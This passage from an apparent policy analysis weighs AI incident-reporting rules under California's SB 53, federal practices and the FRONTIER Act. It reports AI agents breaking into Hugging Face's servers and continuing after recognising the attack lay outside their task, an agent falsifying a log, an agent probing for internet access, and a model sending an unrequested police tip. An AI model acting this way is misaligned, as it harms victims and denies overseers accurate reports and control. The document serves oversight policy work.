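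Arnold and Llerena's higher score is less impressive because it relies on hindsight. It is easy to see now that almost anything newspapers reported in 2026 changed somebody's view of the risk, but Google, deciding at the time, thought it did not need to disclose the Gemini case. The federal definition would therefore make a better legal duty, and Arnold and Llerena's test would be a good guide for a regulator deciding what to add to it.

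These fourteen incidents are also limited to those that became public, and most did so only because companies searched old records after the Hugging Face attack. A better definition would not lead companies to report incidents they never notice.

### Near misses, and too many reports

The federal agencies define a control near miss as an event that fell short of a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. GovAI recommends that governments require companies to report near misses, as well as incidents that occur during training, evaluation and internal use.

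On 8 May, for example, an OpenAI agent tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. A regulator who received a report of that attempt would have known, before any agent got through, which barrier the agents were testing.

Reporting every near miss individually could produce too many reports to be useful, because agents run into barriers all the time. If a company ran a million agent tasks a day and one in 10,000 included a blocked attempt to access something forbidden, it would file 100 reports a day, or 36,500 a year, and nobody at Cal OES would read them carefully. Companies could instead report quarterly totals of blocked attempts by type, and describe individually only those that got past at least one control. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic, aggregated reports for similar reasons, although totals would be of little use to a legislator who needs one clear case.

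Somebody would still have to sort the individual reports. The Carnegie Endowment study that Ziosi co-wrote lists triage of incident information among the choices California must make early, and recommends that the state ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Reading the reports need not take many people. A thousand reports a year at four hours each would take 4,000 hours, or a little over two full-time analysts.

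Cal OES could make better use of the reports by first reading those in which a model hid something from people or repeated a behaviour that the company thought it had fixed. If it sorts them by the damage done instead, a report of an agent that falsified a log and harmed nobody will be among the last it reads, although that report may be the best evidence of misalignment that the office receives.

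### Companies that stop looking

A wider definition of incidents also gives companies more reason not to look for them, because each added category makes careful monitoring more burdensome. GovAI would counter this by specifying what data developers must preserve and by making it easier to trace an agent to the company that runs it. Hugging Face could not identify the model that attacked it, and better tracing would have let it contact OpenAI days earlier.

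Outside evaluators working inside the companies could also help. On 30 November Dario Amodei proposed that federal law provide for evaluators with the same access as employees, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic already works with such evaluators. They might notice a falsified log that the company would rather classify as a software bug.

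Evaluators depend on the companies they examine, which is a weakness. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the work continues. Newsom's advisers suggest that the state license auditors, and consider assigning them to companies instead of letting companies choose. The auditors would give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News, so officials would no longer depend only on the company's account.

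Some AI models have no developer monitoring them. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for independent reporting for AI agents and for open models, which anyone can download and run. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on ordinary local machines could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads from device to device. Only victims and researchers could report such an attack. Californians can already send these reports to Cal OES, but the state would have to change the law to require the office to read them.

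### Getting the facts after the first notice

The 48-hour deadline in Newsom's recommendations would, by itself, make little information available sooner. If the Hugging Face attack had been reportable, Cal OES would have heard by 22 July, a day after OpenAI told the public, instead of by 4 August. A report on the Medicare breach would still have been due 57 days after the event, because OpenAI noticed it so late. Anthropic was also late to detect the Philadelphia tip, which its model sent in July. The company detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October.

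A very short deadline also takes time away from stopping the agents, and an early account may be wrong. A sceptical official who reads a mistaken first report may never see the correction. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice when speed matters, then a thorough report once the event is over or when officials ask. The simple notice would make the 48-hour deadline easier to meet, but the law would need to require the second report, which SB 53 does not.

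Arnold and Llerena would also give authorities the power to investigate, because officials often don't know which details they need until they have read the first report. Their questions include how the company detected the event, whether it had seen warnings, how quickly it told the people affected, when it plans to restart testing, and what it still does not understand. A company that answered them would find it hard to present a tendency in its models as a single accident.

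GovAI goes further and recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. In the Hugging Face case, investigators with legal powers could have studied the May message board and the training runs, which OpenAI excluded from the outside review. Such investigations would be expensive, since even that limited review used about $400,000 worth of AI computing. Investigators would also see trade secrets, and few people have the skills to investigate. These are good reasons to reserve such investigations for a few cases a year, but they matter less when hundreds of agents attack another company.

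Newsom's recommendations would have Cal OES investigate whenever the state orders an emergency shutdown. This could miss the most informative cases, because the state could order a shutdown only with compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the AI. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, was over by the time OpenAI linked the attack to its agents.

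Investigators also need records to examine. Under the October federal practices, companies should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what agents did, analyse root causes and write up the lessons before systems resume operation. The practices are voluntary, but a legislator could copy much of them into a statute.

### Protecting a company that reports

Hoefer points out that more useful reports create greater legal risk for the companies that file them. GovAI therefore recommends piloting *safe harbor* arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly.

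The objection is that a company could break into someone's servers, report promptly and escape the consequences. A narrower protection would cover only the report. Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI, for example, and obtain the original logs through the court, but could not use OpenAI's report as evidence. Amodei's November proposal is compatible with this, because he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the new safety rules.

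Protection of this kind would make reporting less risky for companies without hiding the attack from its victims. It might still be too weak to get a worried company to report candidly, because a lawyer could use the report to work out which logs to ask for. That is a reason to try it on a small scale before writing it into every law.

### Telling legislators and the public

California could require Cal OES to brief the relevant legislative committees in confidence about every report. The objection is that telling more people makes leaks more likely, and that a leak about an unrepaired flaw could help criminals.

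Splitting each report into a sealed part and a part for legislators, and eventually the public, would avoid most of that danger. In the Hugging Face case, the flaw in the package software would have stayed in the sealed part, at least until its maker had fixed it. The other part would have included the instructions, the missing filters, the number of agents and the fact that many continued after recognising that the attack was outside their task. None of this would teach anyone how to break into a server. But it would embarrass the company, and its lawyers would make the public part as uninformative as the law allowed. A list of required facts would limit how much they could leave out.

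Other companies need different information. GovAI wants regulators to check that a developer has fixed the failure and to ensure that others learn from it. The sealed part of a report is more useful for helping others learn, and it can circulate among security engineers without naming anyone.

In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force also said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for companies to alert the government. Arnold and Llerena favour sharing reports with federal officials and the EU, and drawing on the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute. But reports sent to a defence official may become classified, and then fewer legislators could read them or mention them in a debate.

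### Could a federal law replace the state reports?

SB 53 lets Cal OES accept equivalent federal reporting rules in place of the state's own, even if those rules don't require developers to report to California. According to the text at Counsel Stack, guidance documents qualify as well as laws and regulations, if their purpose is to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

Cal OES could therefore in principle accept the October practices. Their definition covers more cases in which an agent escapes its controls, but it excludes cases in which people steal a model's weights and someone dies as a result, because no agent has acted without instructions. Cal OES might reasonably decide that this exclusion means the practices are not equivalent. If it did accept them, federal agencies might receive better evidence about misalignment while California received less.

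Congress could also override the state laws directly. The proposal that drew the most criticism in October was a draft by Anthropic, which leaked to the press after the company shared it with a few congressional offices. According to Tom's Hardware, which cites Politico, the government could block a model that posed a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, even if no harm had occurred yet. An evaluator registered with the Department of Commerce would have to report such a risk within 72 hours, and the department would then ask a federal judge to stop the model's release. No other federal agency could order a halt.

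Because of the threshold, reports made under the draft would still be poor evidence about misalignment. An evaluator who found a falsified log would have to report it only if they could connect it to a possible catastrophe. SB 53's deception category sets a similar condition for companies.

The draft would also have limited what states could do. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that Anthropic wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only if it also passed a very strong federal standard, and that common federal standards made sense for incident reporting. He promised to revise the draft's language on overriding state law. Thezvi answered that the draft was not such a standard. On 20 October, *Anthropic to revise its leaked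 AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company would rewrite part of the draft. By the end of November, Amodei was asking for a federal law that set a minimum and left states free to be stricter.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the bill that has reached Congress. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July. It grew out of a 269-page draft that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The Act would require frontier developers to report safety incidents and accept outside reviews. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), Trahan's office said the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

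The bill's section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unpublished. Obernolte had hoped for a floor vote in December. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

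Senate negotiators were working in September on a separate draft that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argues that companies need one national standard and that conflicting state definitions burden small firms most. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator whose own bill would require incident reports, objects to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers' association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind.

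Differing state rules add little burden to incident reporting at present, because California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. The burden would grow if California alone adopted a wider definition. A federal minimum based on the control-incident definition would give companies a common standard and give regulators most of the cases in the table. A federal ceiling that copied SB 53's definition would also give companies a common standard, but it would stop California from correcting the definition while the ceiling lasted.
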